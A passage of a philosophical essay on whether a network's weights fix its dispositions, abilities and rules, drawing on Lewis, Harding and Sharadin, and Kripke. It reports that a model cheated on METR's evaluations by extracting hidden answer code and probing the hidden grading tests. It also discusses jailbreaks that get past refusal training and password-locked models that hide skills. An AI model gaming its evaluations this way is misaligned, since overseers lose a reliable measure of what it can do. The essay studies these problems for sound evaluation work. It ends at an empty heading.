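A *mimic* produces the manifestation of a disposition that the object lacks. In an example that Lewis credits roughly to Daniel Nolan, a styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck, and a man who hates styrofoam hears it and tears the dish apart. The dish would end up broken if struck, but it seems wrong to call it fragile. Similarly, a chatbot that always gets long multiplication wrong on its own might pass the numbers to a calculator and copy out the result. It would give the right product if asked, but we might hesitate to call the model good at multiplication.

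Lewis thinks that whether a disposition must work through a direct and standard process depends on the word for it. "Fragile" suggests that a thing breaks through such a process, but "lethal" does not suggest that a thing kills through one. People call HIV a lethal virus even though it kills indirectly, by weakening the body's defences against other infections. "Good at multiplication" may be like "fragile", and "dangerous" like "lethal". If a model caused a blackout by getting someone else's program to do the damage, people would still call the model dangerous.

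### Holding the basis fixed

Lewis thought a more complicated conditional could deal with finks. He began from the principle that dispositions are *intrinsic*, meaning that they depend on the thing itself and not on its surroundings (though he allowed that they also depend on the laws of nature). He imagined a sorcerer who has resolved to make one glass unbreakable the moment anyone strikes it. The sorcerer has done nothing to the glass so far, and it is an exact duplicate of the others from the same production line. Since the others are fragile, Lewis concluded that this one is too.

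His repair is to suppose that the stimulus arrives while the basis stays in place. On a first version, an object is disposed to do M under S if it has some intrinsic property B such that, if S occurred and the object kept B for long enough, it would do M. This gives the right answer for the sorcerer's glass, which would break if it kept its structure. But it also implies that Martin's dead wire is live, because B could be the wire's colour. If a conductor touched the wire and the wire kept its colour, the electro-fink would make it conduct electricity.

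Lewis therefore required that S and B together *cause* the object to do M, which rules out the colour. One problem remained. Suppose a glass needs two properties to be fragile, has only one of them, and would gain the other when struck. The property it already has would be one of the causes of the breaking, so the analysis would wrongly count the glass as fragile. Lewis's final version requires B to be everything that the object itself has to contribute:

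An object is disposed to do M under S if and only if it has some intrinsic property B such that, if S occurred and the object kept B for long enough, S and B would together cause it to do M, with no other intrinsic property of the object needed.

When we ask how a network would respond to a new prompt, we should hold only its weights fixed, or some features of them. Lewis points out that a glass that stayed exactly the same when struck would not bend or vibrate, so it would not break. Similarly, a network could not respond to the prompt if every number inside it stayed the same, including the intermediate results that pass from layer to layer.

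The repair classifies both servers' chatbots correctly. If the chatbot asked about poisons kept its current weights throughout its reply, those weights and the question would together produce the recipe, so it is disposed to give the recipe. The other chatbot's current weights would not produce Welsh, so it is not disposed to answer in Welsh.

Holding a disposition's basis fixed doesn't help with masks, because a mask stops the disposition from showing without changing its basis. A glass wrapped in packing material keeps its structure throughout a blow and still doesn't break. Similarly, a model behind an output filter keeps all its weights, but the user still gets an apology in place of the model's output.

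Lewis answered by describing the stimulus more carefully. A poison is disposed to kill people who take it *without the antidote*, and it does kill them. He suspected that whether we also speak of masks is only "a difference between styles of book-keeping". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds a tension between this answer and his treatment of finks. If the packed glass is disposed to break only when struck without packing, and not when simply struck, then it differs in disposition from an unpacked duplicate, which is disposed to break when struck. But Lewis had argued that the sorcerer's glass is fragile on the principle that duplicates have the same dispositions.

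Turyn reports Stephen Mumford's objection that no description of the stimulus could list every exclusion, because infinitely many things can mask a disposition. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman argue that replacing the list with "under ideal conditions" is no better, because even a sheet of paper would break if dropped under ideal conditions for breaking. Similarly, almost any chatbot would write almost any sentence if the ideal prompt included the sentence and asked the chatbot to copy it.

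If a filter blocks the recipe, an easier solution is to define the manifestation as what the model's scores make likely, instead of what reaches the user. The filter acts only after the model has produced its scores, so it no longer comes between the stimulus and the manifestation. This solution requires that we can separate whatever blocks the recipe from the model, which we can't do if it is in the weights.

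### How many prompts count?

On Manley and Wasserman's *proportion account*, as Turyn presents it, an object is disposed to do M under certain conditions if it would do M in a suitable proportion of the cases where those conditions hold, rather than in a single right case. Each case includes every detail that affects the outcome, such as how far a glass falls and how hard the floor is. A glass can be fragile even if a sorcerer or some bubble wrap would save it in its actual situation, because it would break in enough other cases.

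The account also explains how dispositions can come in degrees: one glass is more fragile than another if it would break in more of the cases. The proportion that counts as "suitable" can differ between dispositions. We might call a bank clerk disposed to give away customers' passwords if he did so for one caller in a hundred, but we wouldn't call him disposed to greet callers if he greeted only one in a hundred.

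This seems well suited to language models, since evaluators already report how often a model does something across a set of prompts. But the result depends on which prompts they include. Suppose the chatbot that writes an insult in one reply out of a thousand when a user asks outright also writes one 95% of the time when a playwright wants a line for a villain. If 900 prompts out of 1,000 are outright requests and 100 come from playwrights, its average rate is (900 × 0.001 + 100 × 0.95) / 1,000, or about 9.6%. If the numbers are reversed, it is about 85.5%. The model and its probability of giving each reply to a given prompt are the same in both calculations.

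The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the cases are usually infinite in number, so it is hard to say what a proportion of them means, and that some cases should count for more than others. The first problem is smaller for a language model with a maximum prompt length, because it has a finite number of possible prompts and in principle we could count them all equally. But almost all of them are gibberish, so we would mostly be measuring how the model responds to gibberish. We could instead count each prompt in proportion to how often users send it, but then a model's dispositions would change whenever its users' habits did. Or we could give priority to the prompts an attacker would try. The right choice depends on why someone is asking, and the network's weights don't determine it.

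### Can a mask be part of the thing it masks?

Packing material and antidotes are separate from the things whose dispositions they mask. Philosophers disagree about whether a mask can also be intrinsic to the object. This matters for models that have learned to refuse, because the learned refusal is part of the network itself.

Sungho Choi argues that an object with a built-in safeguard against showing a disposition lacks that disposition. According to Choi, something with the delicate structure of a fragile glass is not fragile if it also has a feature that would destroy this structure as soon as anyone struck it. He thinks this distinguishes dispositions from other properties, since a triangle that would turn into a rectangle when someone started counting its corners would still be a triangle now. Handfield develops this suggestion in *Unfinkable dispositions*, arguing that dispositions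 are not susceptible to intrinsic finks, which are features of an object that would remove its disposition when the disposition was triggered. Handfield and Bird make a similar case about rule-following in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*. They deny that a person could have a straightforward disposition to follow a rule if other, fairly permanent dispositions of his own always masked it.

Ashwell (2010) argues that anyone who accepts finks and masks, and thinks that typical dispositions are intrinsic, should accept intrinsic finks and masks too. Denying that typical dispositions are intrinsic would not help her opponents, because their central argument depends on that claim. Her example is a poisonous berry with an indigestible skin. People who swallow it whole are unharmed, but the poison is still inside.

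Randolph Clarke gives examples involving strength and skill, which Kittle (2015) discusses in *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks*. A strong man might have a condition that saps his strength whenever he touches a heavy object. In another example, Clarke recalls a game of American football he played as a boy, when he broke away from the defenders and ran for the goal but dropped the ball. Clarke thinks he was able to score, but that his own tendency to drop the ball masked this ability.

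Choi replies that this reasoning implies too many dispositions. Aluminium has the kind of structure that makes other metals rust, but it quickly forms a layer of oxide that protects the rest. A healthy bird has weight, which would make it fall if it didn't fly. If built-in masks are possible, then aluminium seems to be disposed to rust and healthy birds seem to be disposed to fall. Choi also thinks the football case needs no mask, because the boy was merely disposed to score some of the time. Turyn agrees about the football case but thinks other cases are harder to explain without a built-in mask. For example, being drunk is an intrinsic state that interferes with abilities a person still has.

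Kittle suggests a way to accept Clarke's cases without absurd conclusions about birds. To specify a disposition fully, we have to state its circumstances. For example, a metallurgist who tests metal rods at 10 to 20 degrees above absolute zero might sort a rod into the pile that is "disposed to break when dropped", but correctly deny that it is disposed to break when dropped in her kitchen. Similarly, it isn't absurd to say that healthy birds are disposed to fall in a vacuum. Dispositions can also differ in strength. It is absurd to say that a bird is disposed both to fly and to fall only if both dispositions are strong and their circumstances are the same, or one set of circumstances includes the other. A boy who scores in 30% of runs and drops the ball in 20% can be disposed to do both.

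### A model that refuses

Imagine two companies that start with the same model, which readily explains how to make poisons. One leaves the weights alone and adds an output filter that replaces these explanations with "I can't help with that." The other fine-tunes the model until it writes that sentence itself. Suppose users get the same replies from both chatbots, whatever they type.

| | Weights unchanged, filter added | Weights fine-tuned to refuse |
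|---|---|---|
| What the user sees | "I can't help with that." | "I can't help with that." |
| If masks can be intrinsic | The model is disposed to explain, but the filter masks this | The model is disposed to explain, but its own refusal masks this, provided the basis survives |
| If masks must be external | The model is disposed to explain, but the filter masks this | The model is not disposed to explain |

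The two views disagree about the fine-tuned model even though they agree about everything it would write.

Whether the basis survives is a further question about the weights. Fine-tuning might have left everything that produced the recipe in place and added something that blocks it, like the skin of the berry. If it destroyed the recipe instead, the model would have nothing to mask, and both views would lead to the same conclusion. Researchers create models that keep a skill but don't normally show it, such as password-locked models, which are trained to perform well only when a set string appears in the prompt. In an ordinary model, it may be hard to tell whether fine-tuning blocked the recipe or destroyed it.

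People who reject intrinsic masks can still describe the danger by saying that the model is disposed to explain how to make poisons after a little more fine-tuning, or in reply to a disguised request that gets past the refusal. The dispute then begins to look again like a disagreement about how to describe the same facts, since a developer who knew all these more specific dispositions would know what to worry about on either view. But a developer who hears only that the model is not disposed to explain how to make a poison may wrongly conclude that the weights contain no recipe.

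The line between the model and its mask is also less clear in software than with glass and bubble wrap. If the filter is also a neural network, an engineer could put it and the model into one file and call the result a single, larger network. The same arithmetic would produce the same replies, but the filter would now be part of the network. If masks must be external, the engineer has removed a disposition by renaming some parts. A defender of this view can reply that the larger network is a different object from the model, just as a wrapped glass is a different object from the glass alone. Turyn agrees that the glass with its wrapping is not disposed to break when dropped, though the glass is. But then what the model is disposed to do depends on a boundary that may be only a convention.

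Allowing intrinsic masks also has a drawback, because we might then have to credit a network with implausible dispositions. A base model has learned to continue all sorts of text, including spam. If some of the weights responsible for this survive fine-tuning, a chatbot that reliably answers "Good morning" with a greeting might count as disposed to answer with an advertisement, and as merely masking that disposition. Choi's bird raises the same problem. On Kittle's approach, we could deny that the chatbot has this disposition in ordinary conversations and still say that it is disposed to produce spam when the prompt is the first half of a spam email. In the poison case, we would likewise have to specify when, and how often, the model is supposed to be disposed to give the explanation before deciding whether a refusal masks anything.

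### Dispositions that depend on the surroundings

So far, we have mostly assumed that a model's own dispositions are intrinsic. Sydney Shoemaker noticed that a key can seem to lose a disposition without changing. His key was disposed to open his front door, but it would lose that disposition if someone replaced the lock. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that McKitrick defends such *extrinsic dispositions* and gives weight, vulnerability, visibility and recognizability as examples.

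The usual reply is that the key has only the disposition to open locks of a certain type, which it keeps whatever lock is on the door. *Against Extrinsic Dispositions* (Park, 2017) also argues against McKitrick, partly because an object would intuitively have its dispositions even if nothing else existed. Lewis makes a related point about Willie, a weakling who is dangerous to mess with only because he has a very big brother. Lewis insists that the disposition protecting Willie belongs to the brother.

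Suppose two airlines use the same model with different hidden instructions, or *system prompts*, and each chatbot recommends its own airline's flights. If dispositions must be intrinsic, the model has the same disposition in both chatbots, which is to recommend whichever airline the system prompt names. On McKitrick's view, the two chatbots can also have different dispositions because their surroundings differ. The intrinsic description helps predict what the model would do for a third airline. A passenger who asks whether the chatbot is biased wants the extrinsic one.

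Tools raise the same problem. If a model only produces text, the words "send $500 to this account" move no money, but they can empty a bank account if its developer has connected it to a payment system. It seems more natural to attribute the disposition to the model and the payment system together, or to accept that the model has become dangerous in the way that Shoemaker's key became useless. We could instead treat the payment system as Willie's brother and say that the danger belongs to it, but it would not have sent the money unprompted, and the model's weights help to determine when it does.

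If some of a model's dispositions are extrinsic, its weights don't determine all of its dispositions. If they are all intrinsic, the weights may determine them, but only as dispositions to act in certain ways given a particular system prompt and set of tools. In either case, a developer who tests a chatbot and then connects it to customers' bank accounts can't rely on the earlier results, even though the weights haven't changed.

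## What does it mean to say that a model is able to do something?

A developer who is about to connect a chatbot to customers' bank accounts may also want to know whether the model can write code that breaks into a server. The model might be able to do this even if it never does so in ordinary use. But being able to do something takes more than having some chance of producing the right output. Harding and Sharadin try to explain what else it takes, drawing on a long philosophical debate about human abilities.

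The abilities in question are general ones. "Jian can hit a home run" is a general claim, and it can be true even while Jian is asleep, if he is a good batter. "Jian can hit a home run on the next pitch" is about one occasion, and it is false if he is asleep.

To test for a general ability, evaluators need a set of questions and a standard of success. Both are easy to supply for two-digit addition, where the questions are pairs of numbers and the standard is the correct sum, but much harder to supply for writing beautiful poetry.

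### Under some conditions or other

Evaluators would learn very little from giving a model a single sum, because it might get the answer right by luck. A failure can mislead them too, since Kevin, the man who tells real Ming vases from forgeries, might misjudge a vase in poor light without having lost his skill. The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished *competence*, the underlying capacity, from *performance*, what someone does with it on a given occasion. Harding and Sharadin think that evaluators of models regularly confuse the two. Models often do much better when the prompt contains a few worked examples or asks for step-by-step reasoning, and "jailbreak" prompts can get a model to answer requests that it normally refuses. In these cases, it is natural to say that a different prompt changes the model's performance but not its competence.

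This leads to what Harding and Sharadin call the orthodox view, which they think most people in machine learning hold without stating it:

A model is able to do X if and only if there are some background conditions under which it reliably does X.

The word "reliably" is there because of cases like UNIFORM, an imaginary model that ignores its input and picks every token uniformly at random. UNIFORM could give any reply that ChatGPT has ever given to the same prompt, but hardly any claim about its abilities is true. It could also look reliable through a run of luck. The problem is worse if the random seed is one of the background conditions, as it is on Harding and Sharadin's way of counting. Suppose UNIFORM has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a random number generator with 2⁶⁴ possible seeds, and is tested on three sums with one-token answers. About 150,000 of those seeds should make it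 get all three sums right, and anyone who started the test from one of them would see it succeed every time. A defender of the orthodox view has to add that reliable success means success with nearly any seed, on far more than three sums.

That repair doesn't fix the other example, in which someone types "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" and the model answers 57. The answer is correct, but it is no evidence that the model can add. One such answer isn't reliable success either, since the model would still say 57 if the sum were 24 + 34. But the background conditions include the rule for turning questions into prompts, and that rule can be anything. Evaluators could use a rule that writes the correct answer into each prompt, such as "output 58" before 24 + 34. The model would then get every sum right with every seed, and the orthodox view would imply that it can add. The view would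 also imply that any model that follows instructions can do any task whose answer fits in a prompt.

Evaluators can make a similar mistake without noticing. Harding and Sharadin cite work by Kıcıman and colleagues, who found that GPT-4 had largely memorised a well-known set of questions about causes and effects. A high score on those questions is therefore little evidence that it can reason about causes. Kevin would be in the same position if he had already seen every vase in the test with its label. He could still work at an auction house that only handled those vases, so he has an ability specific to that job but lacks the general one.

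It may sound odd to deny that a model can do what it has just done. Harding and Sharadin say this is because "can" has a second sense, in which it means only that circumstances allow something to happen, and UNIFORM can write *Hamlet* in that sense.

### If it tried

The conditional analysis of ability says that someone is able to do X if and only if she would do X if she tried. Jaster (2020), in *Agents' Abilities*, traces the idea to David Hume and G. E. Moore, who used it to argue that people could have acted otherwise even if the past and the laws of nature fix everything they do. Harding and Sharadin add a condition of this kind to the orthodox view:

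A model is able to do X if and only if, under some set of background conditions, the following reliably holds across the test questions: if the best explanation of the model's output is that it is directed at doing X, then the model succeeds.

They call this being directed at X "trying", for convenience, and make no claim that a model has a will. We can explain an output by the end it serves and then judge the explanation by how well it predicts what the model would do in other circumstances. This suggests a behavioural test. An output is directed at X if and only if:

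- the model gives a different output when someone changes the prompt in a way that matters to X; and
- the model gives the same output when someone changes the prompt in a way that doesn't matter to X.

In the addition example, the numbers matter and the wording of the question doesn't. Here the model starts by answering 57 to each of three prompts.

| Original prompt | Change 23 to 24 | Write "plus" for "+" | Is the output directed at adding? |
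|---|---|---|---|
| "What is 23 + 34?" | 58 | 57 | Yes |
| "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" | 57 | 57 | No, because the numbers make no difference |
| The same, but asking for a random number between 50 and 60 | Probably another number | Probably another number | No, because the answer changes when only the wording does |

Evaluators can test a rival explanation in the same way. If the model in the middle row is repeating the number the user asked for, changing "output 57" to "output 61" should change its answer, and changing "output" to "say" should not.

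An output can be directed at adding and still be wrong. A model that never carries would answer 52 to 27 + 35, instead of 62. It still passes the test for trying, because its answer would change to 53 if we changed 27 to 28 but would stay 52 if we only reworded the question.

The two conditions are not enough by themselves. A model that multiplied the numbers would answer 782 to 23 + 34, change its answer to 816 when 23 became 24, and still answer 782 when we reworded the original question. It would pass as trying to add, so evaluators would mistakenly attribute its wrong answers to inability. They need a change that separates the two explanations, such as replacing 23 + 34 with 22 + 35, which keeps the sum at 57 but lowers the product to 770. Harding and Sharadin accept that, in general, a good test must include changes that distinguish the competing explanations. To find such changes, evaluators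 need some idea of what else the model might be doing.

### The protocol

Harding and Sharadin turn their definition into a procedure with five steps:

1. Choose a way of testing for the ability and write many questions.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, and carry out steps 3 and 4 for each set.
3. Turn each question into a prompt, give it to the model and record the output.
4. Check every output with a test chosen in advance, such as the behavioural test, and discard the outputs that are not directed at the task.
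5. If there is a set of conditions under which the model reliably succeeds on the questions that remain, conclude that it has the ability. Otherwise, conclude that it doesn't.

In a test of 100 sums, a model that is asked for the answers might joke in reply to 60 and attempt the other 40, getting 38 right. Its ordinary score is then 38%. In step 4, the evaluators discard the jokes, which raises the score to 38 out of 40, or 95%. When they write the correct number into each prompt, the model scores 100%, but they discard all of those answers in step 4. They conclude that the model can add, based on the 40 sums it attempted without being given the answers.

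The strength of the evidence from those 40 sums depends on which ones they were. If the model joked whenever it had to carry a digit, we can't infer anything about harder sums from its 95%. Harding and Sharadin say the evidence is better when the model tries more questions, and that we should be wary when it tries only a narrow range.

Separating trying from succeeding also helps explain why different prompts work. Harding and Sharadin suggest that worked examples in a prompt help mainly by getting the model to try the right task, which would raise the 40. Asking for step-by-step reasoning makes success more likely once the model is trying, which would raise the 95%.

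On Harding and Sharadin's account, evaluators comparing models should look for the prompts that work best for each model, and step 4 rules out prompts that give the answer away. One model may do badly on a prompt that suits another, just as one person might need better light than another to judge a vase. HELM, a large collection of tests for language models, instead uses the same prompts for every model by design, which seems fair but may put some models at a disadvantage.

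### A model that never tries

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests. Harding and Sharadin think this training usually leaves a model's capabilities unchanged and makes the model less likely to try. The training adjusts the weights only slightly compared with pretraining, a little more training undoes it, and jailbreak prompts get around it.

They then consider a model whose refusal training worked perfectly, so that it would never try to write hate speech, whatever anyone typed. The training seems to have removed the ability. But it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, and then their analysis implies that it is able to write hate speech.

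Harding and Sharadin doubt that this conditional has a determinate truth value, because they mean so little by "trying", and their doubt seems justified. When we suppose that a man tries to lift a box, we imagine him deciding to lift it with the muscles he has. But for a model, trying consists in giving certain outputs and varying them with the prompt. If it gave outputs that it never in fact gives under any conditions, it would compute a different function, and Harding and Sharadin would count it as a different model. We could imagine a model that writes hate speech fluently or one that writes it badly, and the perfect model's outputs give us no basis for choosing between them. Its weights might, if the skill is still present but masked.

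Reading the conditional as a simple record of what happens makes matters worse. A model that never attempts a task never fails at it, so the model would count as able to do everything it never attempts. Even UNIFORM would count as able to add, because its outputs don't depend on the numbers and so are never directed at adding. The definition should exclude such cases, and on this reading it doesn't, although evaluators would surely notice if step 4 had left them with no outputs.

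The philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Keith Lehrer raised the same objection about people in the 1960s. A man who is terrified of spiders may be unable even to try to pick one up. He would succeed if he tried, since spiders weigh almost nothing. The conditional is true of him, but many of us would say that he can't pick up the spider.

Harding and Sharadin describe a related case, in which a woman dances well except when she tries to, because trying makes her nervous. They report that the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and colleagues revised the account to handle both cases. In the revised version, someone is able to do X if some action is *practically available* to her such that, if she tried to do it, she would typically do X. The woman might dance if she tried to keep time with her partner, so she is able to dance. The man has no available action that would end with the spider in his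 hand.

For a language model, Harding and Sharadin suggest measuring how available an action is by adding up the probabilities of all the outputs that count as performing it. Hate speech is then unavailable to the perfectly trained model, which is the answer we wanted. But this makes a capability uncomfortably similar to a propensity. If a model has a one in a million chance of writing hate speech in reply to a plain request, the action is barely available to it, however good it would be at it. The best solution is probably to count an action as available if at least one prompt makes it available. A model would then lose the ability only if it refused under every prompt, so a single successful jailbreak would show that it still had it.

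### When behaviour isn't enough

Harding and Sharadin admit that a model's behaviour always leaves some doubt about the best explanation of its output. Their test can't distinguish between two abilities that would produce the same outputs under all conditions. For example, someone who thinks a model understands a story might predict exactly the same replies as someone who thinks it merely tracks which words tend to occur together.

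Evaluators also face more mundane difficulties. Almost any change to a sentence changes its correct translation, so it is hard to find changes that don't matter to translating it. Evaluators could still reword the instruction that comes before the sentence. When they suspect that a model has memorised a question, they may not know how much rewording would make it a new one. Psychologists testing people can also rely on assumptions about how human minds work, but those assumptions may not hold for a network.

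Harding and Sharadin conclude that evaluators may sometimes have to look inside the model. If so, the weights could determine whether a model has an ability even if a complete table of its output probabilities did not. That depends on whether the weights determine what the model is computing.

### Counting successes

Jaster thinks that a single conditional is too simple to capture what abilities are. On her *success view*, someone is able to do X if she succeeds in a sufficient proportion of the possible situations in which she intends to do X. Jaster also requires that there be some such situations. The man who fears spiders is therefore no longer a problem if there are no relevant situations in which he intends to pick one up, because the view then counts him as unable to do it.

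Like the proportion account of dispositions, this view allows abilities to come in degrees. It also covers more specific abilities. As Jaster notes, some people can do a handstand, but very few can do one while drunk. We count situations of many kinds when assessing the general ability, but only those in which the person is drunk when assessing the more specific one.

It is controversial whether language models intend anything, but Jaster's view also covers abilities that need no intention, such as smelling, digesting and reading a street sign without meaning to. If a model's abilities are like these, something other than intention must determine which situations count towards having the ability. Harding and Sharadin's notion of directed output might play that role.

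The two accounts give the same result for the 100 sums when the evaluators simply asked for the answer, since both exclude the jokes and count 38 successes in 40 attempts. They can differ about a model that solves a kind of puzzle only when the prompt opens with one peculiar sentence. For Harding and Sharadin, one set of conditions is enough, so the model is able to solve the puzzles. On the success view, prompts with that sentence may be a tiny share of the situations that count, which would make the ability slight or absent. A security team should use Harding and Sharadin's standard, because an attacker can search for the sentence and then use it every time. A teacher choosing software for her pupils will care more about the proportion of situations in which the model succeeds. Here too, the weights don't determine which situations to count.

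### A model that cheats

In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published three very different figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, all from the same runs (METR, 2026).

The figures are *50% time horizons*. METR has skilled people do most of its tasks, which are mainly in software, and measures difficulty by how long they take. It then fits a curve to a model's results to estimate the model's chance of success at tasks of each length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the horizon as the length at which that chance is 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes an expert two hours, though it may finish much faster.

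GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same standard set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task doesn't allow. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, its intermediate submissions included code designed to reveal the hidden tests METR would use to grade its work.

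| How to treat a run with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as a failure | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard it | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as a success | Over 270 hours | – |

METR normally counts these runs as failures, which gives a figure of 11.3 hours. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, that would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

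If we count cheating as failure, we measure how often the model completes tasks within the rules, which depends on its propensity to cheat as well as its skill. If we count cheating as success, we measure how often the model gets a passing mark by any means. Discarding the runs where it cheats comes closest to step 4 of Harding and Sharadin's protocol, since a run that copies the expected answer is not directed at solving the problem.

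METR normally runs a model six times on each task. If the model cheats all six times on a task that would take a person 20 hours, METR can count the runs as six failures or six successes, but if it discards them, it has no result for that task. This happened with several of the long tasks that would have been most informative about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had few long tasks to begin with, since only 31 of the 228 tasks in the collection it enlarged in January would take a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026). The interval for the 71-hour figure extends up to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

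Discarding runs can also bias the result. If the model cheats mainly on tasks it can't solve honestly, discarding those runs removes its likely failures, and 71 hours is too high. If it cheats whenever it finds a shortcut, including on tasks it could have solved honestly, counting those runs as failures makes 11.3 hours too low. The three figures don't show which happened. To find out, evaluators would have to close the loopholes and run the same tasks again.

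Harding and Sharadin's behavioural test might not catch this kind of cheating. A model that copies from an answer key gives a different answer when the task changes, because the key changes too, and gives the same answer when the task is only reworded. Evaluators could expose the copying by putting a wrong answer in the key and leaving the task unchanged. METR looks for cheating more directly, by searching the runs for suspicious behaviour with keywords, with language models and by hand. Several people then review the flagged runs.

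Step 2 of the protocol suggests another remedy, which is to reword the prompts and tasks. METR believes that the prompts in its software and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. If some wording got GPT-5.6 Sol to solve the long tasks honestly, or at least to try, METR could measure its performance instead of guessing what the discarded runs mean.

METR did not think the model was far ahead of its rivals, but it based this judgment on the long-term trend and on other test results that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

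Cheating also makes it harder to compare models. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports tests by the security company Gray Swan in which the rate of such behaviour ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. If the rates were similar on METR's tasks, discarding the attempts that involved cheating would remove almost none of the data for GPT-6.2 Astra but most of it for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

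In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published newer measurements for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One task was to design a new evaluation for AI models. METR's researchers scored the models' designs and found none of them useful. A task like this has no hidden answer key to copy, but whether a model is able to do it depends partly on what METR's staff consider useful.

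## Do the weights settle which rule or algorithm a network follows?

The weights settle what a network would output, but people can still disagree about what it is doing. Two people might predict the same answer to every sum and yet dispute whether the network is adding at all, or which method of adding it uses. The first dispute, about which rule the network follows, comes from the philosophy of language. The second, about which algorithm it uses, began with the question of whether rocks and walls run computer programs, and computer scientists have recently revived it with a proof about neural networks.

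### Plus and quus

In a 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein, Saul Kripke imagined someone who has only ever added numbers below 57. Asked for 68 + 57, he answers 125. A sceptic tells him that this is wrong, because he has always used "plus" for a different operation called *quaddition*:

*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if both numbers are below 57

*x* quus *y* = 5 otherwise

On this view he should have said 5. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), Kripke thought that only a crazy person could sincerely believe this, but he wanted to know which fact makes it false. The man's past answers don't make it false, because they fit both operations. An instruction he learned at school doesn't either, because the sceptic can reinterpret its words in the same way. She even lets him know everything about his own mind and behaviour. If he still can't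 find a fact that makes addition the operation he meant, she concludes that there is no such fact, and that nobody means anything by any word. Kripke found this conclusion "insane and intolerable", but he rejected every fact that philosophers had offered as a way to avoid it.

Many philosophers would appeal to dispositions. On this view, the man meant addition because he was disposed to answer with the sum, so he would have said 125 if someone had asked him a year earlier. This reply looks even better for a network. Its past outputs are compatible with quaddition, much as training data are compatible with many functions, but we can load the weights, type in "68 + 57" and see what comes out.

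One of Kripke's three objections is that a person's dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that a person would die before they finished reading them, so they aren't disposed to give any answer to sums that contain those numbers. The sceptic can redefine quaddition so that it differs from addition only for those numbers, and then the person's dispositions fit both operations again. A language model has a sharper limit, because its function has no output for a prompt above the maximum length. An operation that matches addition for sums that fit in a prompt, and gives 5 for longer ones, agrees with everything the model would ever output.

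We might reply that the model would give the sum if it could take longer prompts. Kripke considered a similar reply about people with bigger brains and longer lives. He said we have no idea what such people would answer unless we stipulate that they would go on adding, which assumes what we were trying to prove. An engineer may be able to make the same weights accept longer prompts, but if the outputs were nonsense, we wouldn't conclude that the model had been following a nonsensical rule all along.

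Kripke's next objection is that people can be disposed to make mistakes, such as forgetting to carry when they add. If the rule someone follows is whatever he is disposed to do, then a person with this disposition is correctly performing some operation other than addition, and nothing he is disposed to do can count as a mistake.

The last objection is that a disposition concerns what someone would say, while a rule also seems to determine what he should say. Philosophers disagree about how strong this objection is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, almost everyone accepts that a meaningful word has correct and incorrect uses, but many deny that this creates any obligation to use it correctly. Even the weaker claim is a problem for the dispositional reply, which has to separate a person's correct answers from his mistakes without assuming that he meant addition.

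### Adding badly or doing something else well

Suppose a model gives the correct sum whenever both numbers have at most eight digits. When either number is longer, it doesn't carry from the eighth digit to the ninth. For example, it answers 310,000,000 for 150,000,000 + 260,000,000, when the correct sum is 410,000,000. We could say that the model adds but makes mistakes with long numbers. We could also define an operation called "clipped addition", which leaves out the carry in the same cases, and say that the model performs it perfectly.

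The two descriptions predict the same output for every sum, so testing the model on more sums can't decide between them. They differ only in whether 310,000,000 counts as a mistake. If a user wanted the sum, it is the wrong answer. What the user wanted sets the standard for judging the answer, but it doesn't show which rule the model was following. A bookkeeper and a mathematician who studies clipped addition could type the same prompt and judge the reply by different standards.

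Kripke also argued that whether a machine is malfunctioning depends on what its designer meant it to do, since its physical workings include its breakdowns as well as its successes. A pocket calculator's designer intended it to add. A language model's developer wanted correct answers but left the method to training, so nobody designed the weights to carry out any particular procedure.

A defender of dispositions could say that the model is disposed to give the sum, but that something masks this disposition when the numbers are long. The mask would be part of the model itself, which Handfield and Bird, for instance, would not accept. The defender also needs an independent reason to call the missing carry the mask. Otherwise, someone could equally say that the model is disposed to clip every sum and that something masks this disposition when the numbers are short.

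The weights might supply such a reason. Suppose they contain a general procedure for carrying, and another part of the network switches it off at the ninth digit. If an engineer removed that part, the model would add long numbers correctly. Saying that the model adds with mistakes would then be informative. If the weights contain only patterns that work for up to eight digits, there is no general procedure that an engineer could restore in this way.

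Studies of the inner workings of language models have found methods that don't fit either account neatly. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the approximate size of the sum while another used the 6 and the 9 to work out the last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the one. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found many neurons that each respond to a simple pattern, such as a result within a certain range, and called the combination a "bag of heuristics". Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that language models represent numbers along a helix, a shape like a coiled spring, and use it to add.

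These findings count against the claim that such models use the school method. The models may still be adding, since someone who adds by an unusual method is still adding. But if the model that clips long sums turned out to use a bag of heuristics, saying "it adds" would do little more than summarize where its answers are correct. All of this assumes that we can tell whether a set of weights contains a given procedure, and it is hard to define what it means for weights to contain one.

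### Can a rock run a program?

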